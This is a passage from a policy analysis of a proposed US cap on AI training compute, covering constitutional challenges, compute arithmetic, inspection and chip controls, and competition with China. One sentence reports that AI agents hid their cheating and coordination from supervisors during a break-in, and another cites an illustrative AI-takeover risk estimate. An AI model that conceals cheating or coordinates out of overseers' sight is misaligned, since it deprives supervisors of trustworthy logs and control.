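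This argument rarely succeeds. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes for this reason only twice, both times in 1935, according to a Harvard Law Review note, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Four Justices had shown interest in a stricter rule in 2019, and challengers hoped to get one in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The case concerned a charge on telecoms companies that pays for phone and internet service in poor and rural areas. Congress had described the purpose of the charge but let the agency set its size. Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, rejected the argument that Congress must set a numerical limit on every programme that raises revenue, according to The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Delays Delegation's Reckoning for Another Day*. The vote was 6 to 3, with Gorsuch, Thomas and Alito dissenting, according to Ballotpedia's *Federal Communications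 Commission v. Consumers' Research*.

If Congress can leave a number out of a statute, it can surely write one in and let an official revise it, but it must state the purpose of the revisions. A clause that let the Secretary "adjust the threshold as appropriate" would invite a challenge. A clause would very probably be upheld if it required the Secretary to keep the threshold at the lowest level at which current methods could produce a model able to cause mass casualties, and always between 10^24 and 10^26. In a close precedent, *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Court let the Attorney General temporarily outlaw new drugs, even though violators could go to prison, because the statute required an imminent hazard to public safety and listed factors to consider.

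*Vindicating Nondelegation Doctrine*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that none of the Court's precedents prevents it from striking down a delegation. That is true, and the Court might be tempted to start with a law that let one official criminalise most of an industry's research. Congress could avoid the risk entirely by keeping the final say over each change, as S. 2938 does.

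Even if the delegation were valid, the Secretary would still have to follow ordinary administrative law. A court can set aside a new threshold if the department ignored important evidence or failed to explain its choice, and estimates of how fast methods improve differ so widely that companies could challenge almost any figure. The procedure is also slow. Mark and Scher describe up to 90 days of White House review before an agency publishes a draft, 30 to 60 days for comments, and up to 90 more days of review. These steps can take eight months of every year, not counting the time needed to draft the rule and answer comments. They recommend that Congress exempt AI rules from much of this process.

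### A number compared with a definition of intelligence

A criminal law is void for vagueness if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it gives officials no real standard for enforcing it. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015) the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that lengthened prison terms for crimes involving a "serious potential risk" of injury. Judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and guess whether it was risky enough, and they kept reaching different answers.

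A limit of 10^25 operations has few problems of this kind, since a developer can estimate its total in advance. The main uncertainty is whether post-training counts, and a judge would be unlikely to strike down the whole cap over that. Under the rule of lenity, courts resolve serious doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, so a company that passed the limit only through post-training would probably escape punishment.

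The permanent ban on superintelligence is much more vulnerable to a vagueness challenge. Under the definition that Sanders and Casar first published, a developer can't know which tasks count, which people provide the standard, or whether somebody will find an easy way to turn a lawful system into a banned one. The wording in the introduced bill, "across most domains", is a little better, because a department could publish a list of domains and count them. The government could also argue that the law applies to a real system that experts can test, whereas judges in *Johnson* had to imagine a typical crime. Because the ban carries prison terms of up to 20 years, though, a court might well demand a clearer definition. Congress could provide one by naming the tests and scores in advance, but developers could then train their models to score just below the limits.

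A court could reject this definition and still uphold the compute threshold. Judges normally remove the invalid part of a statute and keep the rest if the rest can work alone and Congress would have wanted it. The pause could work without the permanent ban. Congress could make that result more likely by including a clause that keeps the rest of the law in force if a court strikes down one part.

### Congress's power over commerce

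Congress can pass a cap only under a power the Constitution grants it, most obviously its power to regulate commerce among the states. The best plaintiff to challenge the cap would be a university that trained a model on its own chips, inside one state, and never sold it. The university could argue that this training was not interstate commerce.

*Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) almost completely settles whether Congress's power to regulate interstate commerce covers AI training. Two Californians used home-grown marijuana for medical reasons, as state law allowed. The Supreme Court held that Congress could still forbid it, because home-grown marijuana, taken as a whole, could affect the national market and undermine federal control of it. Training has a much closer connection to commerce, since developers buy chips from other states and from abroad, and a free model can replace products that companies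 sell across the country. The Court has set limits on the commerce power, most recently in 2012, when five Justices said that it does not let Congress make people buy health insurance. But a cap would restrict what developers do without compelling them to do anything else.

### How long a lawsuit could delay a cap

The large developers would have the clearest reason to sue, and only one would need to. Cloud companies, trade associations and researchers could join, and so could users, as video makers did in the TikTok case. None would need to break the law first, because courts hear challenges from people who face a credible threat of prosecution.

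The plaintiffs would immediately seek a preliminary injunction, an order that stops the government from enforcing the law against them until the case ends. The judge would consider whether they are likely to win, whether they would suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, which side would suffer more if the ruling went against it, and whether an injunction would serve the public interest. In an emergency, the judge can first grant a temporary order, which normally lasts up to 14 days and can be renewed once.

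Courts treat even a brief loss of First Amendment rights as irreparable harm, but they usually expect a company that has only lost money to wait for a final judgment. The free-speech claim therefore matters at this stage, because a property claim would do little to get a cap suspended during the lawsuit. The government would argue that it also suffers irreparable harm whenever a court blocks an Act of Congress, and that nobody can undo a dangerous training run. The second argument is particularly strong because a company that won an injunction could finish its model before the appeal was decided.

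Since *Trump v. CASA* (2025), a judge generally can't suspend a federal policy for everyone, only for the parties who sued. This would help the government if one small laboratory sued, but would make little difference if all of the few companies able to exceed the cap did.

The two TikTok cases show how much the source of a rule matters. Federal judges blocked President Trump's 2020 restrictions before they took effect because he had exceeded his statutory powers. No court blocked the 2024 Act, which sent challenges directly to the appeals court in Washington, D.C., and gave the company 270 days before the ban began. After losing there, the company asked the Supreme Court for an emergency injunction. The Congressional Research Service's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* explains that the Court treated this request as a full appeal. The Court heard argument on 10 January 2025 and ruled on 17 January,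 two days before the deadline.

Congress could copy that arrangement for a cap, but 270 days' notice would give developers time to train far above the limit before it took effect. A developer running 100,000 A100s at top speed could perform about 7 × 10^26 operations in that time, seventy times the limit. If the law instead took effect at once and challenges began in an ordinary trial court, a judge might rule on an injunction within one to three months. An injunction, if granted, could block the cap during another year or two of appeals unless a higher court lifted it sooner. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, a capability that now takes 10^26 operations would take about 2.8 × 10^24 after two years. Even if the government won, developers could then reach that capability without exceeding the cap.

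A President could also delay a cap without a court ruling. Three days after the Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law, President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days, and he extended the delay several times.

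## How a cap would be enforced inside the United States

A President willing to enforce a cap would need officials who can find out how many computing operations a company has performed and stop it before it exceeds the cap. No federal agency could do that in December 2026. Most of the information exists, because developers log their training runs and cloud companies bill by the hour, but no federal rule in force requires them to report it. An agency's other needs would depend mainly on where Congress set the cap.

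### Chips, days and megawatts

An Nvidia H100 running at 40% of its top speed, a normal rate for large training runs, performs about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day. A developer would need about 32,000 H100s to perform 10^26 operations in 90 days. The table shows the same calculation for other caps, and how long a cluster of 200,000 H100s would take to reach each cap. The power figures assume 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including the rest of the server and the cooling.

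| Cap (operations) | H100s needed to reach it in 90 days | Power they draw | Time on 200,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 320 | 0.45 megawatts | Three and a half hours |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts | A day and a half |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 45 megawatts | Two weeks |
| 10^27 | 320,000 | 450 megawatts | Nearly five months |

Under a low cap, the agency would have to watch far more places. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, renting the chips for a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, which few companies can afford. A run of 10^25 costs about $14 million and one of 10^24 about $1.4 million, which many companies and some universities can afford. A developer can also use fewer chips for longer. Eight hundred H100s reach 10^25 in a year, so an agency that watched only clusters of 3,200 or more would miss them.

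The largest clusters are easy to find, but they can exceed a low cap so quickly that officials have little time to notice. A company may own 200,000 H100s for a lawful purpose, such as answering customers' questions. If it switched them all to training on a Friday evening, it would pass a cap of 10^25 operations early on Sunday. With a cap of 10^27, officials would have months to notice. A high cap is therefore much easier to enforce, though it prohibits fewer training runs.

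Better hardware and methods shorten these times further. Nvidia's B200, the successor to the H100, is more than twice as fast. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on the 16-bit numbers assumed here, so 3,200 of them might reach 10^25 operations in about 45 days.

Congress could regulate data centres instead of computation, as Sanders's bill to halt their construction does. According to LegisLetter's *S. 4214*, the bill covers sites above 20 megawatts that also deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack or use liquid cooling. An inspector can check these features without looking at software. But 20 megawatts can run about 14,000 H100s, enough to reach 10^25 operations in three weeks, and a cluster of 3,200 H100s draws less than a quarter of that power. A power limit would help the agency find the biggest sites, but it could not replace a count of operations.

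### One run, from plan to penalty

Suppose the cap is 10^25 operations and a developer plans a model with 200 billion parameters and 6.7 trillion training tokens. Training it would take 8 × 10^24 operations by the standard formula, so the planned run is legal. The developer rents 3,200 H100s from a cloud company and expects to finish in about ten weeks. The early results are good, so the managers let the run continue, and it passes the cap around day 90.

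The law would first have to require developers to declare each training run in advance, giving the planned parameters, tokens, chips and location. Biden's order required something similar for runs above 10^26 operations, but it has been revoked. President Trump's order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for developers to share models with federal evaluators. According to *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin 2026), a Hoover Institution working paper, that order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or advance approval.

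A declaration is useful even if the developer lies, because officials can compare it with what the developer later does, and lying to a federal agency is already a crime. The duty to declare would have to begin well below the cap. Aguirre and the MIRI draft both start registration or monitoring at a hundredth of their caps. For a cap of 10^25 operations, the threshold would be 10^23, which 32 H100s can perform in 90 days, so the agency would receive many declarations from people who pose no risk of exceeding the cap.

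The cloud company's bill shows how many chips the developer used and for how long, but not how close to top speed they ran. In 90 days, 3,200 H100s perform about 7.4 × 10^24 operations at 30% of top speed and 1.2 × 10^25 at 50%. Only the second total exceeds the cap. To determine which total is correct, officials need the developer's logs of how many tokens the model has processed. A statute would have to say which records both companies must keep, for how long, and when the agency may see them.

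Officials would also want readings that the developer can't edit, such as the cloud company's measurements of power use and chip activity, to check the developer's logs. Axios reports that during the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating and coordination from the people supervising them. Developers increasingly use such agents to run their experiments, so a log could be wrong even if no employee falsified it.

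**Inspection.** If the bill and the logs don't match, an inspector has to visit the data centre. No federal official has a specific power to inspect a training run, so Congress would have to create one. An inspection would normally involve a warrant. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace-safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in, although they don't have to suspect a particular violation to get one. The Court has allowed inspections without a warrant in industries with a history of close regulation, such as mining and gun dealing, but AI has no such history yet.

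In this example, the planned run ends at about day 71 and would reach the cap at about day 90 if it continued. An agency that noticed the chips were still busy after the declared end date would have more than two weeks to order a stop. With 200,000 chips, going from the planned 8 × 10^24 operations to the cap of 10^25 would take seven hours, which is too short for an inspection or a hearing.

For clusters of that size, the agency would need people permanently on site, a live feed of chip activity, or an automatic shut-off. It would also need the power to stop a training run and defend the decision in court afterwards. Federal mine inspectors have a similar power, since they can order miners out of a mine in imminent danger before any hearing.

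Developers save copies of a model's parameters during training, so after the run stopped, this company would still hold a legal copy from day 85 and an illegal one from day 92. The order would have to identify the files to lock or destroy, and the company could have copied them elsewhere by then.

**Penalties.** The prison terms and forced dissolution in the Sanders-Casar bill would be severe enough for most purposes, but prosecutors would have to prove who knew that the run had passed the limit. The declaration would help because somebody signed it. Employees could help more, since a large run involves many engineers who can read a progress chart. Congress could reward those who report a violation, as it does for securities fraud, where informants receive 10% to 30% of the money the government collects.

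### Where one run ends and the next begins

The developer in this example could claim that it had finished one run at 8 × 10^24 operations and started a second from the saved parameters. The EU's AI Act prevents this by counting the "cumulative" compute used to train a model. A cap could do the same by counting every operation that has changed the parameters since training began, regardless of who performed it or how long training paused. Anyone who passed on a model would also have to pass on its total. If a developer trained several models separately and merged them, the merged model's total would be the sum of theirs.

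*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) also suggests counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, because it produces a measurable gain of about 2% at roughly that level. The paper would also adjust the total when a developer reuses an earlier model. Distillation and similar methods can cut the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. Model expansion, which adds parameters to a trained model and continues training it, saves 20% to 76%.

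These rules were written for reporting thresholds, and some would work badly in a cap. The fine-tuning allowance would raise a limit of 10^25 operations to about 1.15 × 10^25, which is tolerable if nobody can use the allowance twice. The adjustment for distillation is more troubling, because a company that distilled a model with 2 × 10^24 operations might have to count it as 2 × 10^25, which would be illegal, even if distillation had saved it only a factor of three. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the estimated savings come from experiments that weren't designed to measure them. Such estimates are good enough for deciding who files a report, but they are a weak basis for sending someone to prison. Aguirre's rule of adding the larger model's compute at least uses a figure that somebody can look up.

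They also want regulators to consider inference. They estimate that a developer can often train a model with a hundredth of the compute and get the same ability by using 100 to 1,000 times more compute to answer each question. A cap can't easily count this extra compute because the developer doesn't know during training how long other people will run the model on each question.

An early draft of California's SB 1047 tried to avoid such adjustments. It covered any model trained with enough compute to be reasonably expected to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This definition would have kept up with better methods automatically, but developers would have had to predict test scores to know whether the law applied. The final version of the bill used a fixed number.

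A statute should also define "operation" carefully. The AI Act counts only floating-point operations, while Biden's order and the Sanders-Casar bill also count integer operations. Chips often multiply and add in a single step, and the statute should explicitly count this as two operations, or a developer could claim half the usual total. Under American export rules for chips, an operation on shorter numbers counts for less, because the rules multiply a chip's speed by the number of bits it works with. If a cap did the same, developers could do more training by using shorter numbers, so it is probably better to count every operation equally, whatever the length of the numbers.

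Repeated work causes a larger discrepancy. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and calculate them again later, which can add a third to the work the chips do. By the standard formula, the planned run in the example takes 8 × 10^24 operations and is legal. With a third more work, the chips' counters would show nearly 1.07 × 10^25, which is above the cap. The law could use either the formula or the counters, but it has to specify which before anyone starts training.

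### Registries, customer checks and limits inside chips

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes eleven mechanisms for stopping runs above a limit, drawn mainly from earlier work by MIRI researchers. It compares some to payroll tax deductions, which collect the money before anybody can fail to pay, and others to tax audits. A cap would need both kinds, because an audit can lead to penalties for a finished run but can't undo it.

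A chip registry could start soonest because it needs no new technology. Manufacturers already put serial numbers on their chips and know who first bought them. Congress would have to require owners to report later sales and moves, as car owners do, and to register the chips they already have. The agency could then use the registry to identify owners it can ignore because they have too few chips. For example, fewer than about 160 H100s could not perform 10^25 operations in a year, even running at top speed on 8-bit numbers. The registry would not show what the chips are doing.

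Customer checks are also nearly ready, technically. A cloud company knows who pays it and how many chips they use. But the rule that the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 to carry out Biden's order covers only foreign customers, so American ones would need a different rule. A developer could also avoid being reported by renting 1,600 chips from each of two companies, since neither would see a run large enough to report. To catch this, both companies would have to report smaller amounts to an agency that adds them up. And a company that trains in its own data centre, as Google, Meta and xAI do, has no outside supplier to check on it.

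Limits built into chips are much further from ready. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that not all of their mechanisms can be used yet, particularly those that require changes to hardware. The simplest is a chip that counts its own operations and stops at a limit, but its count doesn't show whether thousands of other chips are working on the same model. In a training run of 10^25 operations on 3,200 chips, each chip performs about 3 × 10^21. A chip answering customers' questions at the same rate would perform that many in 90 days, so any limit low enough to stop the training run would also stop chips doing ordinary business.

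Two other designs avoid this. With offline licensing, a chip works until it has used up an allowance and then needs a new code from the regulator. Officials can ask what the chip is for before they renew it, but they have to trust the owner's answer. With fixed sets, a chip can exchange data at high speed only with a fixed group of other chips. A group of 256 H100s would take about three years to reach 10^25 operations, but could serve most models to customers. Both designs would have to resist tampering by owners with years of physical access to the chips. Neither would affect chips that companies have already bought, so a cap that took effect in the next few years would rely on records and inspectors.

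### Who would do the work

The nearest thing to an enforcement agency is a small office in the Commerce Department, which was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until the administration renamed it in 2026. Its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes it as the industry's main point of contact in the government. The office makes voluntary agreements with developers, tests models for risks such as cyberattacks, and helps write voluntary standards. The page lists no power to demand records, enter a building or stop a training run.

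In May 2026 CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. The agreements give it some experience with frontier models, but testing a finished model doesn't show how many operations were used to train it.

The office has a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Anthropic spends $10 million on compute and infrastructure in less than three hours, based on Epoch AI's estimate of its spending. The administration has asked Congress to raise the office's budget to $27 million in fiscal 2027 and to fund 34 new AI posts (House Science Committee, *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science*, 2026), though *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the proposed total at $28 million.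 Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to give the office a permanent basis in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year (FedScoop, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

The official staff figures cover all AI work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), including CAISI's. NIST's budget request lists 93 posts for fiscal 2026, equivalent to 82 full-time staff, and only some of these are at CAISI. At the end of September, two CAISI teams, including the one that assesses frontier models, were not hiring, according to NIST (2026).

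The office also hired and fired a director within days in April, lost his replacement a few months later, and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to the White House in June about reports that someone had ordered the publishing to stop. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that in October the administration planned to move three of the testing office's senior officials to the White House. Congress could still build an enforcement agency, but it would start with few experienced people.

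The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long kept at least two inspectors at each nuclear power plant, and bank supervisors have long kept teams of examiners inside the largest banks. If a cap of 10^25 FLOP required two inspectors at each of a hundred data centres, the agency would need 200 inspectors, more than twice the number of people who do all of NIST's AI work. A cap of 10^27 FLOP might involve only a handful of sites, which even a small agency could staff.

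### Koonin's objection

Steven Koonin, a physicist and former under secretary at the Department of Energy, argues that inspection works for nuclear weapons because there is something physical to inspect. A country that wants a bomb needs uranium or plutonium, as well as enrichment plants or reactors. Satellites can photograph the buildings, and instruments can detect a test. Biological weapons are harder to detect, but companies that make DNA to order can check for dangerous sequences, and a government planning an attack might reveal its plans by vaccinating its own people first.

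Koonin thinks AI gives inspectors less to go on than either. The same chips train language models and forecast the weather, and he writes that nobody outside can tell which job they are doing. Anyone with a credit card can rent them, the methods are public, and a finished model is a file that people can copy in seconds. He adds that bank supervision works because a bank needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, while an AI company that disliked its supervisor could publish its models or move abroad.

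Koonin is right that a building's power supply doesn't show what its chips are calculating. But his argument is mainly about international control, and an American agency with a legal right to enter the building wouldn't have to judge from outside. Inside, a large training run looks different from most other work because thousands of chips have to exchange data constantly for weeks. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest using the speed of these connections as a secondary check. Koonin accepts that domestic oversight can make companies accountable, and he would require frontier developers to keep detailed records that the government can see. He objects to treating domestic oversight as control over AI development worldwide.

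Koonin's examples are also too small to show that a high cap would fail. He mentions a 70-billion-parameter model trained on a rented cluster. Training it on 15 trillion tokens would take 6.3 × 10^24 operations, so a cap of 10^25 would allow it. He also says that a bedroom can now be a laboratory, but a single H100 running at 40% of its top speed would need about 800 years to perform 10^25 operations. Only a few companies can perform 10^26 or 10^27 operations in a useful time. Koonin acknowledges that a small number of companies develop the frontier models, and a regulator could quickly identify and locate them.

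That reply gets weaker as the cap gets lower, and better training methods would force Congress to keep lowering it. If methods improve as fast as the highest estimates, a cap that began at 10^25 would have to fall within two years to a level that someone with one H100 in a bedroom could exceed in less than three months.

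## What a cap in one country would do

An American cap would bind American developers while developers elsewhere went on training larger models. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank that promotes innovation, objected that it would "hand China a strategic advantage without eliminating the underlying risks". Spelled out, the argument is:

1. Foreign developers, above all in China, would train models larger than the cap allows.
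2. They would soon catch up with American developers.
3. The result would be worse for safety or national security than having no cap.

Chinese developers could almost certainly exceed a cap of 10^25 operations, and would probably match today's best American models within about a year. Whether that is worse than no cap depends mainly on how dangerous an uncapped race would be.

### Whether Chinese developers would exceed the cap

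China has not agreed to limit training. President Xi told President Trump in November that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes. His statement does not commit any Chinese company to smaller models. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that China might copy an American slowdown because it also wants AI development to be safe. It might, but a country that is behind also has an obvious reason to use the time to catch up.

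Chinese developers' ability to exceed a cap depends on their chips. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced American AI chip that China can buy, and only under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). It calculates about as fast as an H100. The 3,200 chips needed to reach 10^25 operations in 90 days are well within reach of a large Chinese company, but the 320,000 needed for 10^27 would strain even the largest. A high American cap would therefore give China little advantage, since its developers could not easily exceed it, but they could far exceed a low one.

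### How far behind China is

Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed models in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks.

Epoch's figure compares open models with closed ones, not China with the United States. Many of the best open models are Chinese, so it is a fair proxy for the gap between the countries, but companies in both may have stronger models that they haven't released. Developers also train models to do well on benchmarks, which can make a follower look closer to the leader than it is. The British figure covers a field that is very important for security, but it is weak evidence about other abilities, such as doing AI research.

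Both figures come from a period when American companies kept releasing models that others could learn from. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted. It argues that much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using methods Americans discovered. If China took twelve months to make four to eight months' worth of progress, it would be moving at a third to two-thirds of its usual speed.

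That is a large effect, and it is the project's own estimate, not a measurement. MIRI's finding that followers need rapidly shrinking amounts of compute to match a leader is consistent with that estimate, but doesn't show how much of China's progress depends on American work.

The estimate also assumes a halt, which is stricter than a cap. Under the Sanders-Casar pause, companies could keep selling the large models they had already released. If China were six months behind when the pause began, its developers could go on distilling those models much as they do now. This help would fade only gradually as they closed the gap, so they might catch up in less than a year. The slowdown in China would therefore be greatest after the American lead had gone, when its developers would have no more advanced American models to copy.

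American companies could make the effect come sooner by making their models harder to distil and their research harder to steal. The AI Futures Project says their security is far from good enough to stop a foreign government's spies, so if a company raced to build superhuman AI, China might acquire the AI almost immediately. Slowing down while improving security could give the United States a larger lead later. But companies can improve security without a cap, and a cap alone would not make them do it.

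### Whether the result would be worse than no cap

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that the American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The Sanders-Casar pause would make defence harder in one respect, because it forbids anyone to deploy a new model above the threshold. If a Chinese company published a model trained with 10^26 operations, criminals could download it and use it to attack an American hospital, but the hospital could not lawfully use the same model to find its own weaknesses. An exemption for defensive work would reduce this problem.

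If the main danger is that people lose control of an AI system, it matters much less which country builds it. The AI Futures Project gives an example in which full-speed development carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and careful regulation cuts this to around 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. The numbers are illustrative, and the regulation in the example limits risk directly instead of capping compute. Still, anyone who believes these numbers should be willing to give up much of the American lead. Someone who puts the risk at 2% would expect a slowdown to lower it by at most two percentage points, and may reasonably worry more about China.

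The project adds that the United States could speed up again if China were about to become dominant. American companies would still have the chips to do so quickly. But Congress would have to repeal the cap, unless it had already given the President power to suspend it. The government would also need to learn about a Chinese model that might still be secret.

### Moving the training run abroad

An American company might try to avoid the cap by having a subsidiary in Malaysia train the model. Courts assume that a federal statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise, so a cap that didn't mention foreign training probably wouldn't cover the subsidiary. Prosecutors could still argue that engineers who directed the training from California broke the law in the United States.

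Congress can close this gap. In 2012 it extended sanctions on Iran to foreign companies that Americans own or control, and made the American parent liable for violations. A cap could use the same wording. A company whose founders had moved abroad and raised money from foreign investors would be harder to reach. The government's main leverage over such a company, and over foreign developers generally, is the supply of chips.

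In November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted "remote access", meaning renting chips in another country's data centres. Before then, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), suppliers needed licences to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, or to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries, wherever those companies operated.

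| Who trains the model | What the export rules require in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| An American company in the United States | Nothing |
| An American company in Malaysia | Monthly reports from the chip supplier, but no licence for the shipment |
| A Malaysian company in Malaysia | A licence for the chips |
| A Chinese company renting a large cluster in a third country | A licence for the chips, even if they are already installed |
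| A Chinese company in China | A licence, with the H200 as the best chip available |

The rule in the second row would help a company avoid a cap. It also covers Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and exempts American companies in all five countries, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. The rule also removes an unenforced control on exporting model weights, so a company could send a finished American model to its subsidiary and continue training it there.

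The rule is much stricter for Chinese companies. It applies when a data centre gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the export rules' measure of chip speed. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Running at 40% of top speed, those chips would take about thirteen months to perform 10^25 operations. The rule adds together the computing power of data centres that share work, and also covers intermediaries that train models for Chinese companies, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

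The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that rented foreign chips could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third a year later, Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. Singh also reports a claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies built their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which suppliers can't legally send to China. If he is right, the companies may have used smuggled chips or rented chips abroad. The rules did not clearly forbid such renting before November.

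The new rule may not survive a lawsuit. BIS had previously advised that its regulations did not cover the service of providing computing power, and it had asked Congress to pass a Remote Access Security Act, which has not become law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the authority for every part of the rule without that act.

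None of these rules limits the number of operations in a training run. Congress could add such a limit by allowing chip sales only to buyers who promise to stay under the American cap. The government already controls many chips made abroad with American technology, so the condition could cover those too. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a similar condition for whole countries. They could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. He thought building such institutions might take years or decades.

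A chip condition would work best on countries that have no other supplier. Bessent says China has ordered few H200s because it is trying to build its own chips, although he thinks it is probably many years behind. China would have less reason to accept the condition as its own chips improved.

### A cap that waits for China

Congress could avoid acting alone by passing a cap that takes effect only when the President certifies that China has adopted an equivalent one. Such laws are constitutional in principle. In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the Supreme Court upheld a tariff law that let the President end duty-free imports of sugar, coffee and other goods from countries he found to be treating American exports unfairly.

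This version would fully answer the objection as it applies to China, if somebody could verify China's compliance. But it would restrain nobody until both governments agreed, and a President who disliked it could refuse to certify. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said that the United States opposes "anything to control or stifle SI", his administration's name for AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

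The two countries would also have to agree on a limit. Suppose both accepted 10^26 operations. xAI could keep Grok 4, which took about five times as many to train, while no Chinese company could train a model with that much compute. China might see this as a way to preserve the American lead, and ask for a higher limit or for restrictions on using the larger American models. American companies would object to both.

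A provisional cap would put more pressure on China. It could begin at once and lapse after six months unless China joined, much as Aguirre would let the United States lift its pause if other countries refused. China could still use the talks to gain time, but a six-month delay would set the United States back less than an open-ended pause. According to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, the Sanders-Casar bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence, but the domestic pause would not depend on the success of those efforts.

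### Whether inspectors could verify a deal

Choussat and Khoja (2026) argue in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that human inspectors could verify a deal between the United States and China now. Many sceptics think a deal would have to wait for new technology that can check what chips are doing without revealing company secrets. Under their proposal, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could question employees, examine the data centres, and read internal messages, code and records of chip use, but not change anything. Companies already keep most of this information for their own purposes, and AI agents could help the inspectors search it.

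To find hidden projects, inspectors would collect production and sales records from chip makers and compare the total with the number of chips each country had declared. They would also check satellite images and electricity use. Choussat and Khoja point out that American and Russian inspectors counted nuclear warheads on each other's bases for more than two decades.

Companies would object to showing a rival their code. Choussat and Khoja reply that governments can already steal most of it through spies, hackers or employees who change jobs. But an inspector with access to every code repository could get nearly all of a company's methods, while a thief may get only some of them. If much of China's progress depends on American methods, inspection could itself shrink the American lead.

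Hidden chips are a bigger problem under a low cap. Suppose a country has the equivalent of a million H100s and inspectors can account for 99% of them. The missing 10,000 could perform 10^25 operations in about a month, but would need about eight years to perform 10^27. A deal with a high limit could therefore tolerate some smuggling and bad records, while a small error in the count could defeat one set at 10^25. Inspectors would also need access to military and other government laboratories, which may be much harder to negotiate than access to companies.

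The AI Futures Project is less confident about present methods. It thinks embedded auditors would be enough inside the United States. It wants stronger hardware checks for an international deal, such as devices that monitor traffic between chips, because a government can tamper with equipment in ways that a company probably wouldn't. It also expects the two countries to struggle to agree on auditors.

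Choussat and Khoja say that if one side withdrew its permission, the other could still slow the first down with export controls, sabotage of chip suppliers or cyberattacks on training runs. Those threats might discourage cheating, but they could also start the cycle of retaliation that a deal is supposed to prevent.

### What the United States and China have agreed

In September 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from both governments, though Washington calls the talks the "Super Intelligence" dialogue and Beijing calls them the AI dialogue.

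Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After it, he announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither the September announcements nor Bessent's account of Shenzhen includes a limit on training or a right to inspect companies. The new chip rule took effect on the day the two leaders met.

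Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs appear to be the main unresolved issue.

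## Where Congress and the White House stand

No agreement with China obliges the United States to limit training, so Congress would have to impose a cap on its own initiative. It almost certainly won't do so while Donald Trump is President. He opposes binding limits on AI development and can veto any bill. Democrats take over both chambers in January, but they won't have the votes to override him. Members of both parties have written AI safety bills this year, but most of the bills wouldn't limit the size of a training run.

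### The votes

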